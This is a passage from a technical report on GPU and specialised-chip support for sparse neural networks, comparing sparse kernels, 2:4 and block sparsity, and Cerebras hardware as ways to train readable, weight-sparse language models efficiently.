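| Macko and Boža | RTX 4090 | 50% | 1 | Dense | 1.3 times |
| Macko and Boža | RTX 4090 | 5% | 1 | Dense | 5.6 times |
| Lu and colleagues | H100 | 50% | 16 to 32 | Sputnik | 3.9 times on average |
| Lu and colleagues | H100 | 50% | 16 to 32 | Flash-LLM | Up to 1.8 times |
| Lu and colleagues | H100 | 50% | 16 to 32 | SpInfer | Up to 1.6 times |
| Kim and colleagues | A10G | 50 to 70%, plus sparse inputs | 1 | Dense | 1.9 times on average |
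| Kim and colleagues | L4 | 50 to 70%, plus sparse inputs | 1 | Dense | 2.1 times on average |

All these tests measure text generation with small batches, where sparse kernels are most likely to outperform dense ones. Kim and colleagues found no consistent gain over dense multiplication when the model processes a prompt, and suggest using dense kernels for that stage. Training resembles prompt processing, so none of these speedups would make a sparse model faster to train.

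### Matrices with more than 99% zeros

The densities in these tests are 50 to 700 times as high as those in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Kernels for much sparser matrices exist, mainly for scientific computing and programs that search large graphs. According to Lu and colleagues, many of the scientific kernels are designed for matrices with more than 99% zeros.

Kim and colleagues tested SPDP on a public collection of scientific matrices, about 85% of which are more than 95% zeros. It was not consistently faster than Sputnik or cuSPARSE, Nvidia's general sparse library. They explain that with so few nonzero values, working from a list of them is better than decoding nearly empty tiles. This agrees with the limits calculated above, but they compared the kernels only with each other, so their test does not measure *e*. Scientific matrices also often have their nonzero values clustered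 along diagonals or in blocks, which makes them easier to process than the scattered weights of a readable network.

Graph-search kernels may suit readable networks better, because they multiply a very sparse matrix by a list of inputs that is also mostly zeros. In Gao and colleagues' models, only about a quarter of activations are nonzero. *Celty* (2026) notes that existing kernels of this type target matrices with close to 99% zeros, and proposes a version for the more moderate sparsity of pruned language models.

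Very sparse rows can also leave much of a kernel's capacity unused. In a matrix 2,048 columns wide with a density of 0.001, each row has about two nonzero weights, so a kernel that assigns 32 threads to each row would leave about 30 of them idle. A larger model with *r* = 1 has more nonzero weights per row, about 65 in the wide layer described earlier, but these would still not fill the 256 places that Macko and Boža's kernel loads at a time. A kernel for readable networks would need to process several rows together.

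Small matrices are also hard to speed up. An 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix with a density of 0.001 has about 67,000 nonzero weights. An H100 could read these in less than a tenth of a microsecond, but starting a kernel usually takes several microseconds. Sparsity would give its full benefit only if the matrices were much larger or one kernel handled many layers.

### Skipping inactive neurons

Activation sparsity has produced gains with large batches, including during training. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia trained models in which fewer than 1% of the neurons in each MLP block are active for an average token. They used ReLU and added a penalty to the loss for every activation above zero.

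Their MLP blocks have three weight matrices instead of the two described earlier. The gate matrix computes a value for each neuron that determines whether it is active, the up matrix computes a second value, and the block multiplies the two. The down matrix then turns these products into the block's output. If a neuron's gate value is zero, its product is zero, so the GPU can skip that neuron's weights in the up and down matrices.

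A sparse kernel first needs a list of the active neurons. An older format, ELLPACK, packs all the nonzero values of a row at the start of that row. But the gate values are computed in tiles on different processors, and no processor holds the whole row. Packing the row therefore requires a second pass through memory or makes the processors wait for each other.

The new format, TwELL (Tile-wise ELLPACK), avoids this by packing each tile separately:

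1. The matrix units multiply the inputs by the gate matrix in the ordinary dense way.
2. Before a processor writes a finished tile to main memory, it packs the positive values in each row of the tile into a short list, together with the numbers of their neurons. A list covers 256 neurons and has 32 slots, one for the count and 31 for values. With so few neurons active, the chance of running out of slots is negligible.
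3. A second kernel assigns 32 threads to each token. For each active neuron on the token's lists, they load its weights from the up matrix, compute its second value, and multiply this by the gate value. They then load the neuron's weights from the down matrix and add its contribution to the output.

Training needs another format, because the number of active neurons varies widely and the busiest tokens can have more than ten times the average. Tokens with few active neurons go into a compact list, and the rest into a dense matrix that the matrix units can process. Cetin and colleagues compared their models with otherwise similar ones trained without the penalty, on H100 GPUs:

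| Model size | Forward pass | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 17.0% faster | 1.5% slower |
| 1 billion | 18.1% faster | 7.1% faster |
| 1.5 billion | 18.8% faster | 11.6% faster |
| 2 billion | 20.5% faster | 21.9% faster |

The sparse models scored about as well as the others on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, sparsity lowered the average score from 46.4% to 46.2% and raised the loss by about 2%. A model with SiLU, the smoother activation function common in current language models, scored 47.1%, so ReLU may also reduce ability somewhat.

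The largest training gain is due partly to sparse activations taking up less memory, as well as to skipped arithmetic. The memory saved let the researchers process more text at a time on each GPU when they trained the 2-billion-weight model. That run used 22% more memory in total than the dense one, whereas the smaller sparse models used 19 to 28% less.

### Why so much skipped work saves so little time

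In the 1.5-billion-weight model, an average of 29 out of 5,632 neurons are active in each block, so the GPU skips 99.5% of the arithmetic in the up and down matrices. But it still processes the gate matrix and the attention weights in full. The up and down matrices contain about 42% of the model's weights. If time were proportional to the number of weights, skipping both matrices completely would make the forward pass about 1.7 times as fast.

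The largest speedup that Cetin and colleagues measured at any penalty was about 30%. With the strongest penalty, less than one neuron per block was active on average, and the up and down matrices took almost no time. They must therefore have accounted for only about 23% of the original running time. This is less than their share of the weights, probably because GPUs are most efficient at large dense multiplications.

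At the penalty the researchers recommend, the forward pass became 18.8% faster, taking about 16% less time. Although the kernels skipped nearly all of the arithmetic for the up and down matrices, they thus removed only about two thirds of the time spent on them. Doing 0.5% of the arithmetic in about a third of the time gives an *e* of about 0.016. This rough estimate is close to the 0.01 implied by Gao and colleagues' trials. Different tokens activate different neurons, so the GPU can't load a tile of weights once and use all of it for many tokens.

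A GPU with weaker matrix units benefits more from sparsity. The dense multiplications took about 800 microseconds on Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, compared with 400 on the H100, while one of the main sparse operations ran 1.34 times as fast as on the H100. Sparse training therefore gave larger speedups on the RTX PRO 6000. The same is likely true of sparse weights, since the ceiling on *e* depends on how fast the matrix units are compared with the rest of the chip.

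Each neuron in these models still has about 2,048 nonzero weights in each of the three matrices, so the models are not weight-sparse and their neurons are no easier to trace. Inactive neurons are easier for a GPU to handle than sparse weights, because it can skip a whole row or column of weights for each inactive neuron and load all the weights of an active one from consecutive addresses. Inactive neurons save work in the weight gradient too, whereas with sparse weights this gradient stays mostly dense. The one advantage of sparse weights is that their positions do not depend on the input, so a program can arrange them once in whatever order suits the chip, instead of making a new list of active neurons for every token.

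### What better kernels could still gain

Much of the barrier to sparse training is programming work. Gao and colleagues would need sparse kernels for each step of training, sparse storage for all their weights, and training code that can use both. They consider these problems solvable but think they are unlikely to scale up their models drastically without this work.

AI systems that write GPU kernels could do some of this work. Sparse multiplication is well suited to automated search, because a program can check each new kernel's output against that of a slow but reliable version and measure the new kernel's speed. These systems could also lower the cost of programming enough to make it worthwhile to write kernels for readable networks, which have far fewer users than pruned language models.

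However, no kernel can run faster than the GPU's circuits allow. On an H100, a perfect kernel for scattered weights would be about six times as fast as the one Gao and colleagues tried, if their *e* of 0.01 also holds at lower densities. With *r* = 1, a sparse model would then need 16 times as much GPU time as a dense one to run on large batches, instead of 100 times. The ratio would be higher for training unless the program also avoided computing the full weight gradient.

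Some of the delays inside sparse kernels also come from the hardware. *Celty* found that its kernel spent up to 40% of its time working out row numbers and waiting because several threads needed the same part of on-chip memory. The paper concluded that software alone could not solve this and proposed changes to the GPU. Removing these delays completely would make the kernel at most 1.7 times as fast.

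Better software could help most when a model generates text for one user. In that case, a kernel that stores 16-bit column numbers could in principle reach an *e* of 0.5 at any density. A sparse model with *r* = 1 would then take only twice as long as a dense one to produce each token on existing chips.

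## Fixed-pattern sparsity in recent GPUs

Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip zeros in the 2:4 pattern since 2020, but this at most doubles the speed of a matrix multiplication, even if only one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Skipping whole blocks of zeros saves far more time, but the remaining blocks are densely connected, and no one appears to have tested whether people can interpret such a network. Scattered weights have to be processed by other circuits, whose speed is falling further behind that of the matrix units.

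### How a matrix unit uses the 2:4 pattern

As Xiuyi Qin explains in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026), the matrix unit takes one of the two matrices in compressed form and the other in full. Suppose a group of four weights is 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.3, and the matching inputs are 2, 4, 1 and 10. The multiplication then works as follows:

1. A program compresses the group in advance to the values 0.5 and −0.3, each with a two-bit number for its position.
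2. The matrix unit reads the positions and picks the second and fourth inputs, 4 and 10.
3. It multiplies each weight by its input and adds the products to the running total: 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.

A dense multiplication needs four products for this group, and a sparse one needs two. A row of *K* weights therefore takes *K*/2 products instead of *K*, so the speedup is at most a factor of two.

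This formula does not include the number of nonzero weights, because the compressed format reserves two places for every group and the matrix unit multiplies whatever is in them. For a row of 2,048 weights, the unit computes 1,024 products whether half the weights are nonzero or only two are. With two, 1,022 of the products are zero. At densities up to 0.5, the sparse efficiency *e* is therefore at most 2*d*, which is 1 at a density of 0.5 and 0.002 at 0.001. A sparse model with *r* = 1 and a density of 0.001 would take 500 times as much computing time as a dense one, instead of 1,000 times.

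A pattern with one nonzero weight in every thousand would allow a much higher maximum speedup. But the matrix unit would have to take in a thousand inputs for each product and select one, whereas a 2:4 unit takes in two inputs per product. Larger groups bring back the wiring and data movement that make scattered weights inefficient.

Very sparse networks barely have to change to fit the 2:4 pattern. A group of four weights breaks the pattern only when at least three of them are nonzero. If the nonzero weights are placed at random with density *d*, the probability of this is about 4*d*³. A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix has about a million groups, so about four would break the pattern at a density of 0.01, and usually none would at 0.001. Models like those of Gao and colleagues could therefore use 2:4 hardware almost unchanged, without becoming harder to interpret.

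Training would become at most 1.5 times as fast, because the weight gradient would take as long as before and only the other two matrix products in a training step, the forward pass and the input gradient, could take half the time. To speed up both, the weights must fit the pattern along rows and columns, since the groups must run along the dimension that the matrix unit sums over, and the backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix.

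Gao and colleagues found that 2:4 sparsity increased speed, especially when 1 to 50% of the weights were nonzero, but generally by less than twofold. Because the weights change at every step, a program has to compress them again each time, once for each direction. The researchers found it difficult to combine this compression with the multiplication. Ideally, the kernel that chooses which weights to keep would also compress them, which would avoid an extra trip through memory.

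### From Ampere to Rubin

Nvidia introduced 2:4 sparsity with its Ampere GPUs in 2020 and has kept some form of it in every generation since. Nvidia often advertises the speeds its GPUs reach with sparsity. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, points out that Nvidia quotes 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, when the figure without sparsity is 989 trillion.

The other rates in the table come from NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* and the specifications in its *Vera Rubin NVL72*. They are in quadrillions (thousands of trillions) of operations per second for one GPU.

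| GPU generation | Number format | Dense | Sparse | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 16-bit | 0.99 | 1.98 | 2 times |
| Hopper | 8-bit | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| Blackwell | 8-bit | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Blackwell | 4-bit | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| Blackwell Ultra | 8-bit | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4-bit | 15 | 20 | 1.33 times |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17.5 | Not listed | |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35 | 50 | 1.43 times |

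NVIDIA lists a dense rate of 30 and a sparse rate of 40 for a module with two Blackwell Ultra GPUs, so the gain of 1.33 for the single GPU is not a misprint. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin* that NVIDIA raised the dense 4-bit rate by half and left the sparse rate unchanged. They say that programmers had mostly ignored 2:4 sparsity because forcing half of a model's values to zero made the model less accurate.

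Blackwell also changed the pattern for 4-bit numbers. Qin describes the new one as a paired 4:8 pattern, in which each group of eight values forms four pairs and at most two pairs can be nonzero. Models retrained for the 2:4 pattern cannot use the new one without further changes. A network with a density of 0.001 would still fit almost perfectly, since a group would rarely have nonzero weights in more than two pairs.

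AMD's GPUs and Meta's MTIA chips also accelerate 2:4 sparsity, according to *SpenseGPT* (2026). But Chu and colleagues say AMD dropped support on the MI355X for several 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit formats to save chip area. Software support is also shrinking. In 2026 vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running compressed language models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity because few people used it.

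### Rubin's adaptive compression

Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, applies the 2:4 pattern to values that a model computes as it runs. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues expected this "adaptive compression" to remove only values that were already zero, and so to leave accuracy unchanged. Nvidia's later description, in NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture*, shows a different process for attention:

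1. The matrix units multiply the queries by the keys in the ordinary dense way, which gives a score for each pair of tokens.
2. As the scores leave the matrix units' own memory, the GPU compresses them to the 2:4 pattern and records the positions of those it keeps.
3. The softmax, the step that turns scores into shares that sum to one, processes only the remaining scores.
4. The matrix units multiply these shares by the values, which are still dense, and skip the missing half.

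The GPU therefore discards half the scores, whether or not they are zero. In July, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) noted that Nvidia had published no accuracy data and that an early test of Rubin did not seem to use the feature. Nvidia presented some results the following month, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that sparse models scored about as well as dense ones on the benchmarks shown. Nvidia also said that the feature covers the MLP blocks and the other layers of the attention block, and that most models can use it without retraining.

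Qin tested a similar method, which keeps the two largest of every four attention scores before the softmax, and compared it with lowering numerical precision. The sparse version was sometimes better at finding information in long texts, but never significantly better on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Discarding small scores may sharpen attention, which helps with retrieval but not reasoning.

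Adaptive compression does not skip any weights. In the attention step above, neither matrix contains weights. In an MLP block, the activations are sparse but the weights stay dense. On earlier GPUs, only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse. If this is still true of Rubin, a layer that uses adaptive compression cannot also skip zeros in its weights.

A readable network could instead use the feature for its activations. In Gao and colleagues' models, a quarter of activations are nonzero. If these are scattered at random, about 5% of groups of four contain more than two nonzero values, so the compression would rarely discard anything. The gain would still be at most twofold, and it would replace the gain from 2:4 weights.

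Ibarra and colleagues report that kernels written for Blackwell also run on Rubin. Existing programs for 2:4 weights should therefore still work. They also report that Feynman, the generation after Rubin, will have instructions for moving sparse data that avoid unnecessary loads, stores and multiplications. These instructions could help with scattered weights if they can collect individual values from arbitrary addresses, but Ibarra and colleagues do not say whether they can.

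### Matrix units are pulling ahead

For scattered weights, the speed of the CUDA cores matters more than any fixed pattern. The CUDA cores have become faster since the H100, but the matrix units have improved much more. The next table uses the rates in NVIDIA's Rubin specifications and the H100 figures given earlier. The last two columns show the CUDA cores' speed divided by the matrix units' speed.

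| Format of the dense model | H100 matrix units (trillion per second) | Rubin matrix units (trillion per second) | Ratio on H100 | Ratio on Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 4,000 | 0.061 | 0.033 |
| 8-bit | About 2,000 | 17,500 | 0.030 | 0.0074 |
| 4-bit | Not supported | 35,000 | | 0.0037 |

The CUDA cores perform about 60 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second on the H100 and 130 trillion on Rubin. Every row of the table uses these rates.

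When arithmetic limits speed, each ratio is also the ceiling on *e* for scattered weights. With *r* = 1, a sparse model would therefore need at least 16 times the GPU time of a 16-bit dense model on an H100, and at least 31 times on Rubin. Compared with an 8-bit dense model, the minimum rises from 33 times to 135 times. Moving from an H100 to Rubin may make a kernel for scattered weights about twice as fast, but it makes the dense model four to nine times as fast.

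The ratio at 16 bits has stopped falling, however. From Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit matrix throughput grew only 1.6-fold, about as much as CUDA core speed. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, because it expects most training and use of models to move to those formats. The disadvantage of scattered weights will therefore grow mainly for developers whose dense models work well at low precision.

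At 4 bits, skipping scattered zeros may no longer be worthwhile. At a density of 0.001, a perfect kernel on Rubin would be 3.7 times as fast as multiplying by all the zeros. But the kernel Gao and colleagues tried on an H100 reached only about a sixth of its maximum possible speed. A kernel that did no better on Rubin would have an *e* of about 0.0006. Treating the sparse matrix as dense would then be faster, and a sparse model with *r* = 1 would again need 1,000 times as much GPU time as a dense one. This assumes that the sparse model also works with 4-bit numbers. Otherwise, it could not use the fastest matrix units even when treated as dense.

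Generating text for one user depends mostly on memory speed instead. Rubin reads 19.2 trillion bytes per second, according to NVIDIA's specifications, 5.7 times as many as an H100. Sparse and dense models both benefit from this, but the CUDA cores have sped up less than memory too. If each nonzero weight and its position take up four bytes, Rubin's CUDA cores can apply the weight to only about 13 tokens in the time it takes to read those bytes, compared with 36 on an H100. A sparse model therefore needs smaller batches to benefit fully from the faster memory.

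### What 2:4 weights gain in practice

Qin timed the weight multiplications of two language models with about 8 billion weights each, on batches of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The table shows typical speedups from adding the sparse pattern to a matrix already in the lowest precision that language models commonly use on each GPU. For the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, it also shows speedups with 8-bit numbers.

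| GPU | Number format | Speedup over dense |
|---|---|---|
| L40S | 8-bit | 1.65 times |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.42 times |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 8-bit | 1.33 times |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 4-bit (4:8 pattern) | 1.40 times |

If a lower precision is still available, using it is better than making the weights sparse. On an H100, a 16-bit matrix with the 2:4 pattern ran at 74% of the speed of a dense 8-bit matrix and introduced at least five times as much error into the layer's output. The 2:4 pattern removes half the weights, which higher precision in the rest cannot undo, whereas storing numbers in fewer bits changes each weight only a little.

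This helps explain why few developers use 2:4 sparsity, but it applies to dense models, which must have half their weights removed to fit the pattern. A network trained with one nonzero weight in a thousand would lose almost nothing by fitting it. Such a network could also use low precision, if its few nonzero weights can be rounded without too much loss of accuracy.

The speedup also depends on how much text the GPU processes at once. *SpenseGPT* compared sparse and dense multiplication on Nvidia's B200, using the matrix sizes of a 32-billion-weight model. Sparse multiplication was sometimes slower than dense with small batches and up to twice as fast with large ones.

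When memory is the limit, the speedup comes from storing fewer bits. A 2:4 matrix with 16-bit values stores a value and a two-bit index for half its positions. That averages 9 bits per position, so a dense matrix is about 1.8 times as large. With 4-bit values, the average is 3 bits, and a dense matrix is only about 1.3 times as large. *CAST* (2025) reports that models with 7 and 13 billion weights generated text 1.40 to 2.09 times as fast with 2:4 weights as with dense ones. The top of this range exceeds the twofold speedup that skipping arithmetic can provide, so something else must have contributed, perhaps more efficient use of memory.

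Pruning a finished model to the 2:4 pattern usually requires retraining. Sparse-Llama, a pruned version of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, was retrained on 13 billion tokens. When Qin ran it on an H100 with 8-bit numbers, it processed prompts 27% faster than the dense model and did about as well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In Qin's own retraining runs, perplexity recovered within 250 million tokens but the models still did far worse on GSM8K, so perplexity can make a pruned model look more capable than it is.

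Another option is to train with a pattern from the start. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) did this with models of 0.5 to 3 billion weights, using a looser pattern that allows six nonzero values in every eight. The pattern reduced quality less in models whose weights could only be −1, 0 or 1 than in models with 16-bit weights. The three-valued models also tolerated sparser patterns before their quality collapsed. But a 6:8 pattern removes only a quarter of the weights, which does little to make connections easier to trace.

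### Skipping whole blocks

Block sparsity can save much more time than the 2:4 pattern. Researchers using the Alps supercomputer in Switzerland trained transformers with up to 95% of the MLP weights set to zero in blocks as large as 128 by 128. During training, their program repeatedly removes blocks with small weights and restores some that appear useful. For each remaining block, the kernel looks up the corresponding inputs, loads them as a dense tile and multiplies the block by that tile on the GPU's matrix units.

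On very large matrices with 95% zeros, this kernel was up to 16.7 times as fast as the best dense kernel. A perfect kernel would have been 20 times as fast, so *e* was about 0.84. For scattered weights on an H100, *e* is about 0.01 to 0.02.

The gains for whole models were smaller, because the attention weights stayed dense:

| Test | Block sparsity in MLP weights | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Largest matrix tested | 95% | 16.7 times |
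| MLP blocks of a 405-billion-weight Llama model | Up to 95% | Up to 8.8 times |
| Whole 1-billion-weight Llama model, in use | 95% | Up to 1.6 times |
| Training a 1.4-billion-weight GPT-2 model | Up to 80% | 1.1 times |

A Llama model reportedly ran 2.2 times as fast on 16 GPUs. Training sped up only slightly, partly because the program used dense multiplication until 60% of the weights were zero.

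The researchers describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, but their results are mixed. Setting up to 80% of the GPT-2 model's MLP weights to zero cut training time by 10% but made the model somewhat worse, raising its perplexity from 4.79 to 5.19. Image models with 95% sparsity were 3.6 to 7.1 percentage points less accurate than dense ones. In an earlier test on image models, the team behind PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, reported a speedup of up to 1.46 times with less than 2% loss in accuracy.

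The Alps experiments also compared block sizes. Surprisingly, with up to 70% of the MLP weights at zero, the GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 5.95 when the program removed individual weights, but only 5.11 to 5.15 when it removed blocks. This does not show that blocks are generally better, because the program restored a much larger share of the weights at each update when it worked with individual weights, which may have disrupted training. Restoring weights also changes how many are nonzero, so the models may not have been equally sparse.

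### Whether patterned networks stay readable

No published experiment appears to have measured whether training with 2:4 or block-sparse weights makes a network easier to interpret. But the two patterns connect units so differently that one probably produces more interpretable networks than the other.

The 2:4 pattern alone does not make a network readable, because a unit with 2,048 possible inputs can still have 1,024 connections, far too many for a person to follow. The pattern is useful for readable networks only as a way of running weights that are already much sparser.

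Blocks are harder to reconcile with readability. A 2,048-by-2,048 matrix with a density of 0.001 has about 4,200 nonzero weights, but a 128-by-128 block contains 16,384, so a network this sparse could not have even one such block per matrix. In the 65,000-wide layer described earlier, the same density allows about 260 blocks. If each were in a different one of the layer's 512 rows of blocks, about half the units would have no connections and the rest would have 128 each.

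A unit with 128 connections might still be manageable, but all 128 units in the block would receive the same inputs. The network could then spread one concept over many units, as dense networks do, and sparse weights are meant to discourage this. Each block might instead have a single understandable function, which would let people interpret the network block by block. They would then know what each block does, but not necessarily how it works inside. Smaller blocks would be easier to interpret, but they generally run more slowly.

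Reordering units might get around this problem. The numbering of neurons in an MLP block is arbitrary, so a program can rearrange them without changing what the network computes or how many connections each neuron has. If groups of neurons use similar inputs, the program could gather their weights into fairly full blocks after training. But all layers share the residual stream, so its channels need an order that suits every layer. Connections that are close to random would also stay scattered in any order.

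The closest evidence from readable networks comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that the unintended row pattern made training worse but do not report how it affected circuits. A direct test would be to train one model that keeps the largest individual weights and another that keeps the largest blocks, then compare their circuits at equal loss, using a more faithful pruning method than the original one. At an *e* of 0.84, a block-sparse model with *r* = 1 would need only 1.2 times as much GPU time to run as a dense one, so the test would be worthwhile even if blocks preserved only part of the benefit.

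## Chips designed for irregular sparsity

GPUs process sparse weights quickly only when the zeros follow a pattern, but some other chips can skip zeros wherever they fall. Developers have used one of these, Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, to train language models with up to 84% of their weights at zero. None of the results below includes a measured speed for a chip running a network with only one nonzero weight in a thousand.

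| Chip | Language models | Nonzero weights | Used for training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-2 and CS-3 | Up to 7 billion weight positions | About 16 to 50% | Yes | Training runs by Cerebras and its partners |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 370 million | About 65% | No | Estimates from a partial implementation |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | Ordinary dense model | No | Working chip, with the company's own speed figures |
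| Extropic Z1 | Several sizes | Four inputs per unit | No | Trained models, with estimated energy use |

### How the Cerebras chip skips zeros

Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip. The current version, the WSE-3, has 900,000 working cores and 44 gigabytes of memory, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). The memory takes up half the wafer and sits beside the cores, with about 49 kilobytes for each. In total it delivers 21 quadrillion bytes per second, about 6,000 times as much as the main memory of an H100.

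This speed suits scattered weights because the cores depend much less on reusing each number they load. At its dense rate, the WSE-3 needs about 0.7 operations per byte to keep its cores busy, compared with about 295 for an H100. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* reports that each multiplier in the previous version could reach 12 kilobytes of stored numbers at full speed, compared with 128 bytes on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs.

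When a model is too large for the wafer, its weights stay in a separate memory unit, an arrangement that Cerebras calls weight streaming. Sparse training then works like this:

1. The memory unit leaves out the zero weights and sends only the nonzero ones to the wafer.
2. When a weight arrives at a core, its arrival starts the multiplication. The core takes the other numbers it needs from its own memory.
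3. For a zero weight nothing arrives, so the core does no work and moves on to the next nonzero weight.

The wafer's external link carries only 150 billion bytes per second. If a weight and its position take up four bytes, the wafer receives about 38 billion nonzero weights per second and must apply each one to about 200,000 tokens to keep its cores busy. Large training batches can contain that many tokens, but a single user's conversation is too short. Generating text quickly therefore requires storing the weights on the wafer, which has room for about 11 billion nonzero weights with their positions if it stores nothing else.

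### How much faster sparse training gets

In *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment*, Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues (2024) timed a multiplication by a matrix of about 12,000 by 12,000 weights on a CS-3, the computer built around the WSE-3. They report that the speedup was close to the theoretical one, which is 2 times when half the weights are zero, 4 times at 75% and 10 times at 90%. The team included Cerebras employees. In a 2024 announcement, Cerebras put the gain from sparsity in training at up to eight times.

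Cerebras's headline rate for the WSE-3 is 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. Xie and colleagues explain that this rate assumes seven of every eight weights are zero, and that the dense rate is one-eighth as high, at 15.6 quadrillion. For the WSE-2, Cerebras assumed that nine of every ten weights were zero.

At a density of 0.001, a sparse model with *r* = 1 would take the same time as a dense one on this chip if the speedup kept growing in inverse proportion to density, but 125 times as long if the speedup stopped at eight times.

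Even in the better case, the chip gives up some dense speed for its flexibility. The WSE-3's dense rate is about 0.34 trillion operations per second per square millimetre. An H100 is at most 858 square millimetres, the limit for an ordinary chip, so its matrix units reach at least 1.15 trillion per square millimetre. Per unit of area, then, the wafer could process scattered weights at no more than about 0.3 times an H100's rate for dense ones, which is at the top of the range for the research designs described earlier. The comparison is a little unfair to Cerebras because it leaves out the H100's main memory, which is on separate chips.

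### Sparse training runs on Cerebras machines

Cerebras researchers began with a method that trains a sparse model and then makes it dense. In *SPDF*, Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023) chose at random which weights could be nonzero and kept that choice fixed while the model learned from general text. They then let every weight become nonzero during fine-tuning, the short final stage in which a model learns a particular task.

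With 75% of its weights set to zero, a model with 1.3 billion weight positions needed 2.5 times less arithmetic to train. The reduction was less than fourfold because attention scores and the token tables, which make up about 20% of the dense model's arithmetic, stayed dense. The 2.5-fold reduction is a count of operations, not a measured saving in time. Because the connections are fixed, the program can skip zeros in all three matrix products of a training step.

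The sparse start did little harm on simple tasks. When the model turned tables of data into sentences, its score on the hardest of three tests fell from 47.7 to 47.0. It got worse by more at summarising financial articles, where perplexity rose from 8.28 to 11.03. A smaller model, with 125 million positions, lost more on both tasks.

| Model | Weights at zero | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
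| GPT-3 style, 1.3 billion | 75%, then dense | 26 billion tokens | Perplexity on summaries 11.03, against 8.28 for dense |
| GPT-3 style, 6.7 billion | Sparse for most of the run, then dense | Not given | 64% less arithmetic, similar task results |
| Llama 2 style, 1.3 billion | 80% | 112 billion tokens | Moving connections beat fixed ones |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 50% | 45 billion tokens after pruning | Average score 40.5, against 42.1 for dense |
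| Llama 2, 7 billion | 70% | 145 billion tokens after pruning | Average score 38.7, against 42.1 for dense |

The 6.7-billion-weight result is from Cerebras' customer guide *Train a Model with Weight Sparsity*, and the third row is from Cerebras' *Sparsity Made Easy* (2024). Agarwalla and colleagues produced the results in the last two rows by pruning a finished dense model and training it further on eight CS-3 machines. Without the further training, the average score was at most 32.5 at 50% sparsity and 14.5 at 70%. At 70% sparsity, the retrained model was slightly better at writing code than the original, probably because its further training included Python, but its score for knowledge of the world fell from 46.5 to 38.4.

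These runs show that the hardware and its software can train sparse models of a useful size, but not that they can train readable ones. The first two models ended up dense, and the others kept at least a fifth of their weights. Even a sparser model that Cerebras pruned on a CS-2 kept about 16% of its weights, about 160 times the density of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The experiments also measured the models' ability without examining their circuits.

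Training an interpretable model on this hardware would require changing which connections it uses as it trains. The early CS-2 software supported only fixed connections, but the library that Cerebras released in 2024 includes SET, RigL and gradual pruning. It also includes a fast routine for finding the largest values in a matrix, which Gao and colleagues' training method needs after every step. Their method also computes the full weight gradient at every step, which limits the gain from skipping zeros to a factor of three. Changing connections every hundred steps or so, as in one of the guide's examples, would avoid most of that work.

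Tuning would be less of an obstacle if settings such as the step size carried over from one level of sparsity to another. In *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024), Dey, Bergsma and Hestness, all then at Cerebras, present a way of scaling a network so that the best settings stay the same at any width or sparsity.

Agarwalla and colleagues report that sparsity alone made their models generate text up to three times as fast even on a CPU, the general-purpose processor found in any computer. But their program stores one bit for every weight to mark whether it is nonzero, which wastes memory when very few weights are nonzero.

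### Cerebras in 2026

Cerebras still supports sparse training, but it now sells its machines mainly for running models. In March 2026, its documentation for software release 2.10.0 still listed the sparse-training guide. In the prospectus for its May share sale, Cerebras (2026) described its cores as "optimized for sparse linear algebra".

Cerebras released the CS-4, a machine with three wafers, in August. Its product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, leads with the claim that it generates text up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. The quoted rate is 750 quadrillion operations per second, which The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* identifies as a sparse figure. If Cerebras again assumes that seven of every eight values are zero, the dense rate is about 94 quadrillion.

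Cerebras has not changed its wafer design to favour sparse weights. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) explain in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that the CS-4 uses the same wafer design as before at twice the clock speed. They expect buyers to generate tokens on it and read prompts on other chips, because reading prompts requires more arithmetic than the wafer handles well. Training also requires more arithmetic than the wafer handles well. OpenAI, the largest customer, uses the wafers to run mixture-of-experts models, which have dense weights.

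This commercial success indirectly helps readable networks because it keeps Cerebras making a chip that can skip scattered zeros, even though its main customers don't need that ability. But it also gives the company less reason to improve sparse training, since its money comes from fast text generation.

### Loihi 2 and programmable logic

Neuromorphic chips are inspired by the brain and consist of many small units that hold their own state and exchange messages. On Intel's Loihi 2, 120 cores run small programs that act as neurons. When a neuron produces an output, the chip sends it along that neuron's connections, and each receiving core multiplies it by a weight in its own memory. The chip leaves out connections with zero weight, so they take no time or energy.

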